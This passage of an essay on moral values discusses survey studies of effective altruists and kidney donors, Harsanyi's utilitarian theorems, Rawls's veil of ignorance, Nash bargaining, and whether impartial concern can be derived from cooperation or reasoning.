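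The Achuar and Quichua don't fit that description, because they live under the same conditions. The Mapuche of Chile and their non-Mapuche neighbours don't fit it either. They have intermarried for over a century, but in the game with the common pot the Mapuche contributed 33 per cent of their money and their neighbours 58 per cent. History may have left each group with a different stable norm, but such differences are not contradictions, because an Achuar who thinks 43 per cent is a decent offer and a Quichua who thinks 25 per cent is enough can each be consistent.

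Inconsistency arises when two of a person's rules apply to the same case. Suppose a man gambles away the money he had saved to repair his roof, and then an exceptional storm destroys his house, which even a new roof wouldn't have saved. He was both reckless and unlucky. Two neighbours who accept both of Cosmides and Tooby's rules, and agree about everything that happened, can still disagree about whether to help him rebuild, because neither rule determines whether his recklessness or his bad luck should count for more.

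## The measured values of effective altruists

The two neighbours would have an easier choice if they cared only about how much good their help would do. They could stop arguing about recklessness and luck, and ask whether the same money would help somebody else more. Effective altruists try to make many of their charitable decisions this way, so they are the obvious people to study to see whether people can replace the usual mixture of values with something simpler.

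*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to compare self-described effective altruists with other people on the main questionnaires about moral values. It also included people who had donated an organ to a stranger. These donors are at least as generous as effective altruists but belong to no philosophical movement.

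### Three groups and four questionnaires

The researchers recruited self-identified effective altruists through the movement's online forum, a chat group for people who have pledged part of their income to charity, and the philosopher Peter Singer's Twitter account. They hoped for 319 people, but 206 completed the survey in 90 days. They excluded 87 of these for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with someone else, which left 119.

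The 65 organ donors came from a university laboratory's existing network, and the laboratory had independent proof of their donations. All had given a kidney, and eight had also given part of a liver or bone marrow. The 176 controls came from a paid survey site. The researchers chose some to resemble the effective altruists in nationality, gender and age, and others to resemble the donors in nationality, gender, age and ethnicity.

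Everyone answered Haidt's original questionnaire and Curry's, along with two newer scales. Kahane, Everett and colleagues built one of these, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017) because they thought psychologists were studying only half of utilitarianism. Most experiments used stories like the one about pushing a man off a bridge to save five others. Those stories measure willingness to harm people, which is also associated with psychopathic tendencies, but not concern for strangers, the part of utilitarianism that inspires people to give money away.

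Kahane and colleagues collected 94 statements from the literature on utilitarianism and asked eleven moral philosophers, including Singer, to comment on them. They kept 77, gave these to 960 people online, and used factor analysis to narrow them down. The final scale measures agreement with two principles, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Impartial beneficence is the principle that one should promote the greatest good for all, without favouring those close to oneself. One of its five statements is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. Instrumental harm is the principle that harming some people is permissible when it produces a greater good for others. One of its statements is that it is right to harm an innocent person if that is a necessary means to helping several others.

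In the general population, people's scores on the two principles were almost unrelated. People with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely associated, as one would expect of people who accept or reject utilitarianism as a whole.

The other new scale was the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Bain and colleagues presented in *Moral expansiveness* (2016). Respondents say which beings and things belong inside their circle of moral concern, from relatives and compatriots to foreigners, criminals, animals and plants. Crimston and colleagues found that the scores helped predict volunteering and willingness to make sacrifices for others, even after accounting for several existing measures.

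### Results by scale

Law and colleagues registered predictions in advance for only eight of the scales. They expected both altruistic groups to score higher than controls on care, fairness, impartial beneficence and moral expansiveness, and lower on the scales for loyalty to family and group. In the table, "same" means they found no statistically significant difference from controls.

| Scale | Prediction | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
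|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Moral expansiveness | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Care (Haidt) | Higher | Same | Same |
| Fairness (Haidt) | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Fairness (Curry) | Higher | Lower | Same |
| Loyalty (Haidt) | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Family (Curry) | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Group loyalty (Curry) | Lower | Same | Higher |
| Authority (Haidt) | None | Lower | Same |
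| Purity (Haidt) | None | Lower | Lower |
| Reciprocity, deference, heroism, property (Curry) | None | Lower | Same |
| Instrumental harm | None | Higher | Same |

Only four of the eight predictions were right for the effective altruists. They scored higher than any other group on impartial beneficence, but below controls on ten of the twelve scales in Haidt's and Curry's questionnaires. The exceptions were care and Curry's version of group loyalty.

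The most surprising result was that effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above controls on instrumental harm, and 1.18 above organ donors, although the movement's founding texts explicitly reject the principle. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 83 per cent of controls score below the average effective altruist, but a randomly chosen control would still outscore a randomly chosen effective altruist about one time in four.

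Effective altruists can score higher than other people without agreeing with the statements. If controls averaged 3 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2, the average effective altruist would score about 4.2, close to "neither agree nor disagree". Law and colleagues point out that people may accept such statements to show that they are consistent utilitarians, without intending to act on them, and the study did not measure whether anyone would.

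Effective altruists had a wider moral circle than controls. They expressed more concern for members of their own group, people whom others revere or despise, outsiders, and even villains. They also expressed more concern for animals, including those with simple minds, but not for plants or landscapes. However, they expressed less concern for friends and family than either of the other groups did. Their concern was therefore more evenly spread as well as wider. The donors also had a wider moral circle, but they cared about friends and family as much as anyone.

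### Altruism without unusual values

The donors did something extreme for a stranger, yet they mostly hold conventional values. They gave as much weight as controls to family, reciprocity, deference, bravery, property and authority, and more weight to group loyalty. They were no more willing than controls to harm some people for the benefit of others. Evidently people can be strongly impartial without giving up ordinary moral commitments, so generosity doesn't explain it when effective altruists score low on those commitments.

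Some findings about donors are uncertain. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), an earlier study of 61 kidney donors and 58 controls, found that donors cared more than controls about harm but did not differ on Haidt's other foundations. In the later study, donors did not differ from controls on care and scored lower on fairness, loyalty and purity. With about 60 donors in each study, chance could easily explain the discrepancy. Both studies found that donors were high in impartial beneficence but no more accepting of instrumental harm, so that result is more reliable.

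Most of the donors were women and most of the effective altruists were men, so some of the difference between the groups may come from gender rather than from their kind of altruism. Law and colleagues decided not to adjust for gender because the same imbalance exists among effective altruists and organ donors generally.

### Politics, self-selection and fairness

Haidt's theory would also predict low scores for loyalty, authority and purity in any group of left-wing people. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that works on AI safety, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and found that roughly 80 per cent called themselves progressive and only two called themselves conservative. Law and colleagues did not match their controls on politics. To learn how much effective altruism itself contributes to the low scores, a researcher would have to compare effective altruists with other progressives of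 similar age and education.

Politics is a less convincing explanation for the low scores on reciprocity and family. The effective altruists matched controls on care and group loyalty and scored higher on both of the newer scales, so they cannot simply have avoided the top of every scale, as the Japanese respondents may have done on Haidt's revised questionnaire.

Recruitment may have made effective altruists look more utilitarian than they are. People who found the survey through the account of Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, are probably keener on utilitarian principles than the average member of the movement. The questions may also mean something different to people who have studied moral philosophy. A utilitarian who always keeps her promises might rate promise-keeping as only slightly relevant to right and wrong, because she thinks it matters through its effects, while someone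 who often breaks promises might rate it as extremely relevant. Their answers describe what they think morality is about, and are a poor guide to which of them can be trusted. Law and colleagues note that they would need larger samples to check whether effective altruists interpret the questions as other people do.

The fairness result is the hardest to interpret because both questionnaires combine equal shares with rewards in proportion to contribution, which Atari and his colleagues later separated. Law and colleagues suspect that effective altruists care a great deal about equality and very little about merit, and that the two cancel out in the fairness score. This is plausible, since effective altruists send money to strangers without asking whether they deserve it.

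Effective altruists may also care less about equality itself. Suppose a health charity can treat 10 people in each of two districts, or 25 people only in the district with better roads. Someone who values equal treatment has a reason to prefer the first plan, while someone who wants to do the most good will choose the second. Atari's revised questionnaire could distinguish these explanations. Effective altruists should score high on equality and low on proportionality if Law and colleagues are right, but low on both if they are mainly maximizers.

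### From stated values to donations

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers the same three groups' self-reported giving and their behaviour in several tasks. Effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6 per cent of their income to charity, compared with 10.5 per cent for donors and 3.7 per cent for controls. The standard deviation among effective altruists was 18 percentage points, so a few very large givers may have raised their average. Both altruistic groups also reported more than twice as much volunteering as controls.

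In one task, people made 16 choices between a more effective cause, such as saving lives, and a less effective one, such as improving lives. The researchers then donated a dollar of their own money according to one of the choices. Effective altruists and donors picked the more effective cause more often than controls did. The donors did so even though they scored lower than controls when researchers asked directly how much effectiveness matters. In another task, people chose between keeping a smaller sum of hypothetical money and letting somebody else have a larger one. The donors were the most generous group, ahead of the effective altruists.

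People's stated principles predicted their other opinions better than they predicted their giving. Effective altruists who agreed more strongly with impartial beneficence were more in favour of helping distant strangers and more generous in the hypothetical task. But they were no more likely to choose the effective cause when a real dollar was at stake, and they did not report giving a larger share of their income. The size of a person's moral circle did predict their choices with the real dollar, but not how much they gave in everyday life.

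These results don't show that principles have no effect on giving. If nearly every effective altruist agrees strongly with impartial beneficence, the small differences in agreement can't predict much about their giving. Many may also have decided years ago to give a fixed share of their income, and would keep giving it however strongly they now agree with a survey statement. The evidence that effective altruists act on their values is that they report giving much more than controls do, though some of that difference could be exaggeration, especially by people who take pride in giving.

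Care was a better predictor. Effective altruists as a group rated it no higher than controls did, but those who rated it highest were more supportive of impartial and effective helping on nearly every attitude measure and task, including the real donations. In the companion study, effective altruists scored higher than controls on several measures of reasoning and about the same on most measures of empathy, although they were worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Within the group, empathy and reasoning were both associated with choosing effective causes. These results contradict the popular picture of effective altruists as people who have replaced feeling with calculation, at least for the most committed of them.

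Effective altruists who said they were most willing to change their minds in response to evidence reported donating and volunteering less than others. Law and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning may make people more aware of other uses for the money.

### Loyalty to which group?

Law and colleagues expected people who valued any kind of loyalty more to support impartial helping less. This was mostly true of family loyalty, but the opposite was true of group loyalty as measured by Curry's scale. In all three groups of participants, people who scored higher on group loyalty were more willing to help others regardless of distance or similarity. Among effective altruists, they were also more concerned with effectiveness, and among controls, they chose the effective cause more often in the donation task.

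Law and colleagues tested 15 value scores against seven outcomes in three groups, which makes 315 possible links. If values predicted nothing, about 16 of those would still look significant by chance. But the link between group loyalty and impartial helping appeared in each of the three groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

One possible reason is that altruists think of their group as humanity, or as everyone who can suffer. Law and colleagues tested this by checking whether group loyalty was more strongly linked to impartial helping among people with wider moral circles. They found weak evidence of this among organ donors, which could be due to chance, and none in the other groups.

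The wording of the questions may be a simpler explanation. Curry's items about groups are mostly about helping one's community, while Haidt's loyalty items include pride in one's country's history. Someone who thinks people should help their community may well think they should help people further away too. The analysis also compared people with equal scores for family loyalty, deference and Curry's other values, so its result for group loyalty reflects only the part that doesn't overlap with those values. That part may be closer to public spirit than to taking one's own side.

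### Pledgers and the wider movement

Other surveys broadly agree. In a study of 536 people, *Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) compared members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, with people from the same countries. Pledgers had wider moral circles, enjoyed difficult thinking more and scored higher on both halves of the utilitarianism scale. They were also better at recognizing fearful faces, which counts against the idea that they are unfeeling, though the results on empathy itself were inconclusive.

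Against the researchers' expectations, pledgers were less inclined to maximize in their own lives. They look for the charity that does the most good, but apparently don't search any harder than others for the best restaurant, for example. PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* notes that the researchers did not measure income, which might explain some of the differences, since a tenth of a large salary is easier to spare.

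The pledge commits people to an act, but their reasons for it vary. The organization's *Member motivations survey* quotes a British member who thinks people who are lucky in life should share their luck. This is similar to the rule for sharing windfalls that Cosmides and Tooby attribute to foragers. A German member mentions helping many humans and animals, but also belonging to a group with the same values and having a sense of purpose. Neither member describes just one value, though two members can't represent thousands.

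AE Studio surveyed effective altruists using a version of Haidt's questionnaire with three factors instead of five. They scored low on traditionalism, which covers authority and social norms, and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control, were spread across the scale. AE Studio also surveyed about 125 researchers who work on making AI systems do what people intend. These researchers also scored low on traditionalism, but they valued liberty more and compassion less than the effective altruists did. The two communities overlap and are often lumped together, but findings about one may not apply to the other.

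### Are these values simpler?

The scores fit the idea that effective altruists have simplified their values. People who had systematized their values around helping others, in Ngo's sense, would score much like Law's effective altruists, who are ordinary on care, high on impartial beneficence and low on nearly everything else. The effective altruists' high scores on instrumental harm also fit, because kindness to strangers and willingness to harm both follow from the principle of maximizing welfare, although ordinary people treat them as unrelated. Someone who adopted that principle would have a reason to accept both, which may be why the two go together among philosophers.

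But the same scores could come from people who never had the other values and joined a movement that suited them. To find out, researchers would have to survey people before they encounter effective altruism and again some years later.

Law's public data would allow a quicker check of whether one principle lies behind these values. If so, effective altruists who score higher on impartial beneficence should also score higher on instrumental harm, as moral philosophers do. If the two scores are unrelated, the group may have attracted some people who are unusually kind and others who are unusually unsentimental. It would be harder to test whether fewer factors explain all their answers than explain other people's, since factor analysis needs at least 300 people, according to a common view cited by Kahane and colleagues.

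Effective altruists may still hold the values on which their average scores are low. In an essay on the movement's forum, Greenberg and Ace argue that many effective altruists profess one value but have several. They ask readers who say that only total happiness matters whether they would let a loved one suffer terribly for a 1 per cent chance of sparing 101 strangers the same suffering. The expected number of strangers spared is 1.01, slightly more than the one person who suffers, so a strict utilitarian has to accept. Greenberg and Ace expect that most people who consider themselves utilitarians would not think it a good trade. They list truth, personal happiness and the happiness of loved ones among the values that effective altruists keep, and say they have seen people burn out from trying to suppress these.

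The essay relies on conversations and thought experiments, and some readers rejected its diagnosis. One utilitarian replied that he already looks after himself and his loved ones, because doing so prevents burnout and nobody is born a perfect utilitarian. That may be his real reason, or he may be justifying something he would do anyway, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

Another reader pointed out that someone with many values might still reason mostly like a utilitarian, because welfare matters so much to people and donors can do so much about it. Suppose a woman loves music, her family and her city's old buildings, and also wants to prevent deaths from malaria. If she thinks a malaria charity can do far more with her money than a museum can, she will make the same donation as somebody who cares only about welfare. Her other values would show only in other choices, such as what she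 does with her evenings.

Even a sincere commitment to one principle leaves many questions open. Effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health, animal welfare and research on how to give effectively as the most promising causes, and only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how likely a given disaster is, and some is about how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a child's, or how much, if at all, people who don't yet exist count. Effective altruists have reduced the kinds of thing they value, but their wider moral circle requires comparisons that someone who cares only about people nearby never has to make.

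### Are they more cooperative?

By Curry's definition the answer is mostly no, because effective altruists give less moral weight than other people to six of the seven forms of cooperation on his list. Curry called utilitarians outliers who might have few family commitments, and the results for family fit his description. The donors are the better example of people who combine concern for strangers with the values he thinks hold societies together.

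The questionnaire measures how much people moralize cooperation, not how well they cooperate. Ann can keep filling Bob's bag through a long series of swaps without thinking that returning favours is a moral duty. Her moral views matter more in a single anonymous swap, where Bob has to rely on her conscience.

An effective altruist's conscience may give uncertain protection there. Ann will cooperate if she cares only about the total that she and Bob receive. But she may not if the payoffs are in money, Bob spends his on himself, and Ann gives hers to a charity that does ten times as much good with the same money.

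| | Good done if Bob cooperates | Good done if Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 × 10 + 3 = 33 | 0 × 10 + 5 = 5 |
| Ann defects | 5 × 10 + 0 = 50 | 1 × 10 + 1 = 11 |

Ann now does more good by cheating, whatever Bob does, even though she is unselfish and counts his welfare as much as her own. A person who valued reciprocity or honesty for its own sake would have a reason to fill the bag anyway. Low scores for reciprocity and high scores for instrumental harm are therefore a concern for anyone who deals with an impartial maximizer only once.

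Most effective altruists would probably reject Ann's reasoning. Greenberg and Ace say that many members of the movement are so averse to lying that they dislike even persuasive marketing, an aversion the two attribute to a separate love of truth. The utilitarian who replied to them thought that people should almost always respect the usual prohibitions, because breaking them does more harm than good in the long run. AE Studio also found that effective altruists are higher than the general population in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes cooperativeness. This is modest evidence, since agreeable people may still press their own cause.

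Outsiders may be less willing to trust effective altruists. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) concluded from experiments on how people judge consequentialists that others may see effective altruists unfavorably. People choosing a friend or business partner have good reason to prefer someone who would put them ahead of a stranger. If people choose this way, impartial people may lose opportunities to cooperate however honestly they behave.

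None of the scales measures how people treat those whose aims they don't share. Researchers could ask whether a fundraiser should tell a donor that another charity suits the donor's wishes better, or whether people working on animal welfare should avoid damaging a campaign for global health. Someone could score low on all seven of Curry's values and still answer yes to both questions.

Accommodating other people's aims also requires knowing what they are. AE Studio asked its respondents to predict the movement's opinions as well as to give their own. They expected other effective altruists to rate reducing the risks from AI and other threats to humanity's survival as the most promising work, but the group preferred global health and animal welfare. They also expected over 40 per cent to want the long-term future as the main focus, but only a quarter did. An effective altruist who relied on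 these predictions to compromise with the rest of the movement would have conceded too much to those priorities.

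## Deriving impartial concern from self-interest and agreement

Effective altruists score low on reciprocity as a moral value, but their main principle, to do as much good as possible without favouring anyone, could still have a basis in cooperation. Perhaps self-interested people who had to agree on rules for everyone would choose it. The economist John Harsanyi came closest to proving this. In the 1950s he gave two arguments that derive the utilitarian rule of maximizing the sum of everyone's well-being from rational choice under risk. Earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick had simply assumed that well-being should be added up, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

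### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi imagines an observer who must choose between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the chosen society and having that person's tastes and circumstances. He assumes that the morally better society is the one this observer would prefer. The observer judges each life as the person living it would and follows expected utility theory, multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

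Suppose two societies each have 100 people. In the first, every life has a utility of 50. In the second, 90 people have a utility of 70 and ten have a utility of 10. The observer expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 from the second society, and so prefers it. Because the observer is equally likely to occupy anyone's place, they always pick the society with the highest average utility, which also has the highest total if the populations are the same size.

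The observer can be entirely selfish and still reach an impartial verdict, but only because observers who don't know who they are can't favour themselves. A landowner who knows that he is one of the 90 has no selfish reason to imagine that he might have been one of the ten. In *Contractarian ethics and Harsanyi’s two justifications of utilitarianism* (2013), the philosopher Michael Moehler argues that the demand to ignore one's own identity is a strong moral assumption that conflicts with individual rational agency. Harsanyi's own classification supports Moehler, because *Rational behavior and bargaining equilibrium in games and social situations* (1977) treats ethics as the rational pursuit of society's common interests, and game theory as a separate subject in which each person pursues their own.

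John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The people behind Rawls's veil don't know their chances of ending up in each position. He thought they would secure equal liberties and fair opportunities first, and then choose the arrangement under which the worst-off group does best, a rule known as maximin. In the example, maximin favours the society where everyone has 50. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Rawls objected that Harsanyi's observer gambles with the basic institutions of society.

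Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who always guarded against the worst possible outcome would never cross a road. Rawls could answer that people are born into a society only once, so more caution is reasonable there. But Harsanyi's utilities already include the observer's caution. If a life at the bottom is terrible enough to be worth avoiding at almost any risk, its utility is far below 10, which lowers the average.

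Part of the disagreement is about morality rather than risk. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls modelled reciprocity between independent people, while Harsanyi modelled an impersonal point of view. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation to live longer, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit, but in the unequal society ten people bear the loss and 90 others get the benefit. Rawls complained that utilitarianism blurs this distinction between persons. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, also rejects the assumption that people choosing a social contract should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

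### Why the good adds up

Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem, doesn't need a veil of ignorance. It assumes that expected utility theory applies both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall. It also assumes that two prospects are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, and that one prospect is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

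Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how these assumptions lead to addition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob each get a treat.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Both get a treat | Neither does |
| Opposite luck | Only Ann does | Only Bob does |

Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of a treat in each row, so the two rows are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Expected utility theory then implies that the value of "both" plus the value of "neither" equals the value of "only Ann" plus the value of "only Bob". If "neither" has a value of 0, the value of "both" is the sum of the values of "only Ann" and "only Bob". Extending this reasoning to all outcomes shows that the overall good is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi makes the weights equal by also assuming that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being.

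The proof is valid, so a critic has to reject an assumption or dispute what the conclusion means. People who value equality can reject the claim that the two rows are equally good, because opposite luck is certain to leave either Ann or Bob worse off than the other. The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection, about fairness. Suppose there is only one treat, and giving it to either of them would be equally good. Expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

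### Utility and well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's conclusion is utilitarianism. Harsanyi derives utilities from people's attitudes to gambles, and Sen and Weymark saw no reason to assume that these utilities measure amounts of well-being.

Suppose eight more years of life are exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 20 more years or none. If 20 years have a utility of 1 and none a utility of 0, eight years have a utility of 0.5. Suppose the same is true of Bob, and a doctor can give them eight years each or give one of them 20. Both options have a total utility of 1, so by Harsanyi's formula they are equally good. But if well-being is proportional to years of life, the first option produces 16 units of well-being and the second 20, so a utilitarian should prefer the second. Harsanyi's formula would then be a form of prioritarianism,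 the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi's theorem needs a further premise. Harsanyi has to show that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. This seems implausible at first, because it means that playing double-or-quits with all their well-being would be just as good for them as keeping what they have.

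Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "amount of well-being" had a definite meaning before anyone chose a way to measure it. In a comparison Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from her work, warehouse workers can agree that one box is bigger than another without settling what "twice as big" means, since a box with sides twice as long has eight times the volume. Greaves thinks the early utilitarians left "well-being" similarly vague, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using gambles, and his critics are arguing about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later granted that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that favours this kind of reply, but he still did not find the resulting case for utilitarianism compelling.

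Greaves may have successfully defended Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but the name of the formula doesn't affect the doctor's choice. Anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions has to be as cautious about inequality between people as each person should be about risks to their own life. This is an important result, but it doesn't require maximizing total years of life.

Some effective altruists draw much bolder conclusions. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* uses the theorem to support a strong case for putting animal welfare ahead of human welfare, and the idea that the noblest aim might be to maximize the number of people who ever live. Both conclusions need more than Harsanyi assumed, because the theorem applies to a fixed list of individuals. Hens' interests count only if hens are on the list, and the theorem doesn't determine who belongs on it.

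It also can't settle how many people there should be. World A in the earlier puzzle has ten people at 100, and world Z has 10,010 people at 2. An observer who is sure to exist in whichever world is chosen would choose A, where the average is 100. Someone who wants the highest total would choose Z, where the total is 20,020, compared with 1,000 in A.

### Dividing ten units

In a real negotiation, people know who they are and can refuse to deal. Suppose Ann and Bob can produce ten units of some good by working together, and nothing by working apart. Ann gains 1 from each unit she receives and Bob gains 3. Giving Bob all ten units would produce the highest total gain, but Ann would then have no reason to work with him.

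In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that gives the largest product when the two people's gains, each measured against having no agreement, are multiplied together. If Ann gets *x* units, the product is *x* × 3(10 − *x*). This is 75 when they get five units each and 72 when the split is six and four either way, so five each is the solution. Bob gains three times as much from each unit, but this makes no difference because it triples the product for every split. Nash wanted to avoid comparing one person's gains with another's, which a utilitarian has to do.

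Bargaining power does affect the split. If Ann could produce four units on her own, her gain from an agreement would be whatever she gets above four. The product becomes (*x* − 4) × 3(10 − *x*), which is largest when Ann gets seven units and Bob three. Ann's share rises because she would have four units without an agreement, even though she needs the units no more than before.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargains like this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His formula compares the share of their possible gain that each person gives up, and here it leads to the same splits as Nash's. He did not let people profit from having made others worse off, so if Ann's four units came from raiding Bob's store, the split would go back to five each. He also argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps such agreements with others who will keep them, provided people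 can tell fairly well who has this trait.

Now add Clara, who would gain 6 from each unit but has nothing to offer.

| Rule | Ann | Bob | Clara | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, without Clara | 0 | 10 | – | 30 |
| Nash, without Clara | 5 | 5 | – | 20 |
| Nash, if Ann could get 4 alone | 7 | 3 | – | 16 |
| Highest total, with Clara | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Bargaining, with Clara | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

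Each person's column shows the units they receive, and the last column shows the sum of everyone's gains. Clara would benefit most, so a utilitarian would give her all ten units. Ann and Bob can produce and divide the units without her, so bargaining leaves her with nothing. If she could stop the work, Nash's formula would give each person a third, even though her needs would be the same.

### People and animals with nothing to offer

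In a 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian*, the philosopher Tyler John names the global poor, animals, and threats to humanity's survival as effective altruism's three priorities, and traces all three to utilitarianism. Most of the intended beneficiaries are in Clara's position. A hen can't make an agreement, and someone born in 2300 can't repay a favour or punish a wrong done today. A child who sleeps under a mosquito net will probably never meet the stranger who paid for it. Poor countries have some bargaining power through trade, migration and natural resources, but this mainly gives outsiders a reason to deal with whoever controls the resources, who may not be the people most in need.

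Ordinary cooperation therefore can't explain why anyone should help these groups impartially. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. In *Contractarianism*, Moehler defends such a morality as a way to secure peaceful long-term cooperation that benefits everyone involved. That aim is narrower than doing the most good. Superrationality means cooperating because one expects similar reasoners to choose as one does. It might add some partners, but not animals such as hens, which don't reason in a similar way.

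Some replies keep the idea of mutual benefit and look for indirect ways to protect those outside the agreement. Ann may love Clara and insist on a share for her, but then Ann's concern came before the agreement and didn't result from it. People who might become disabled have a reason to agree to help anyone who does, but this gives them no reason to help hens, since they can't become hens. Generations also overlap, so parents can make agreements with their children, who make agreements with theirs. This might protect a farm's soil, because the children would notice if it were exhausted. It wouldn't protect anyone from buried waste that will start to leak in 300 years, since every generation until then could treat the next one fairly and leave the waste where it is.

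In Rawls's version of the agreement, the parties don't know which generation they belong to, so they have a reason to save for later ones. Charles Beitz argued that they shouldn't know their country either, and Mark Rowlands that they shouldn't know their species, though Rawls resisted both extensions. T. M. Scanlon's version drops self-interest. He holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that someone could reasonably reject, and that people follow principles no one could reasonably reject because they want to be able to justify themselves to others. On this view, Clara can object to getting nothing even though she has no power, and a trustee could object on behalf of an animal.

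These theories include Clara because they start from a moral idea about who deserves a justification, so they don't derive concern for her from anybody's interests. They don't lead to the highest total either. Scanlon compares individual complaints, and Ann, who did half the work, could reasonably reject a principle that gave Clara all ten units.

### A common currency for rival groups

The psychologist Joshua Greene connects utilitarianism with cooperation between groups. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), he argues that feelings such as gratitude, loyalty and vengefulness evolved because they help people cooperate within a group. The same feelings make conflicts with other groups worse, because each group is sincerely attached to its own rules. Greene calls this the tragedy of commonsense morality. He advises people to trust their feelings in everyday dealings within the group, and to reason more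 slowly when groups disagree about what is right. For those disagreements he recommends utilitarianism, which he renames deep pragmatism. He thinks people with different moralities can use effects on people's experience as a common currency, because nearly everyone cares about happiness and can understand the idea of impartiality.

Suppose 1,000 villagers want to quarry a hill that 300 neighbours consider sacred. Each villager would gain 2 units of happiness and each neighbour would lose 5. The gains total 2,000 and the losses 1,500, so by this calculation the quarry should go ahead. This settles the dispute clearly, even though neither side accepts the other's rules. But the neighbours think the hill matters apart from how upset they would be to lose it, and the calculation counts only their distress. They therefore have little reason to accept a common measure that leaves out what they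 want to protect.

They might also do better by bargaining. If they can block the only road to the quarry, they can demand compensation worth at least 1,500, or refuse to sell at any price, as some people would refuse to sell a grandparent's body. Greene can fairly reply that bargaining rewards whoever controls the road, and that he wants a standard both sides can recognize as impartial. But then the groups need some commitment to impartiality before they will accept his currency.

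Alfano, who has worked with Curry and favours the theory of morality-as-cooperation, makes several other criticisms in *Varieties of moral motivation*. He doubts that groups fight mainly over moral principles, and thinks they more often fight to dominate each other or to resist domination. Greene argues that people refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five others because a quick emotional reaction interferes with their reasoning. Alfano objects that such reactions occur within about 200 milliseconds, while reading the story takes about 20 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to think.

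Alfano's most important objection is that universal benevolence is not evolutionarily stable, so it probably wouldn't last in a world of scarce resources. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that people will become unconditionally kind, since cheats can exploit a population that always cooperates in the swaps between Ann and Bob. It is less of a problem if utilitarian reasoning is a method of settling disputes, because courts and governments could enforce the decisions they reached with it, and punishment can sustain almost any norm. But groups might never agree to set up such institutions.

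### Reason, evolution and strangers

Peter Singer agrees that concern for others began with relatives and useful partners, but denies that it has to stop there. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up somewhere they didn't plan to go. For example, people first learned to count for practical purposes, then went on to prove theorems that had no practical use. Moral reasoning can develop in the same way. People who want to justify their conduct to their group can't just say "because it benefits me", since nobody else has a reason to accept that. Once they have learned to look for reasons that don't depend on who is speaking, "because it benefits us" starts to look equally arbitrary.

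John gives a historical argument that might support Singer. Bentham and Mill used utilitarian reasoning to argue for the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the decriminalization of homosexuality, long before most people agreed. This is suggestive, but Quakers opposed slavery for religious reasons, and Bentham and Mill disagreed with each other about colonization. The kidney donors in Law's study also raise a difficulty for Singer, because they were highly impartial without belonging to any philosophical movement, and so sympathy may lead some people to the same impartial concern that others reach by reasoning.

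Singer also needs to explain why people should trust the impartial conclusion more than the partial feelings they started with. In 2012, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered with an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024) explain such arguments in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunker argues that natural selection is like the pill, because it gave people whatever values helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

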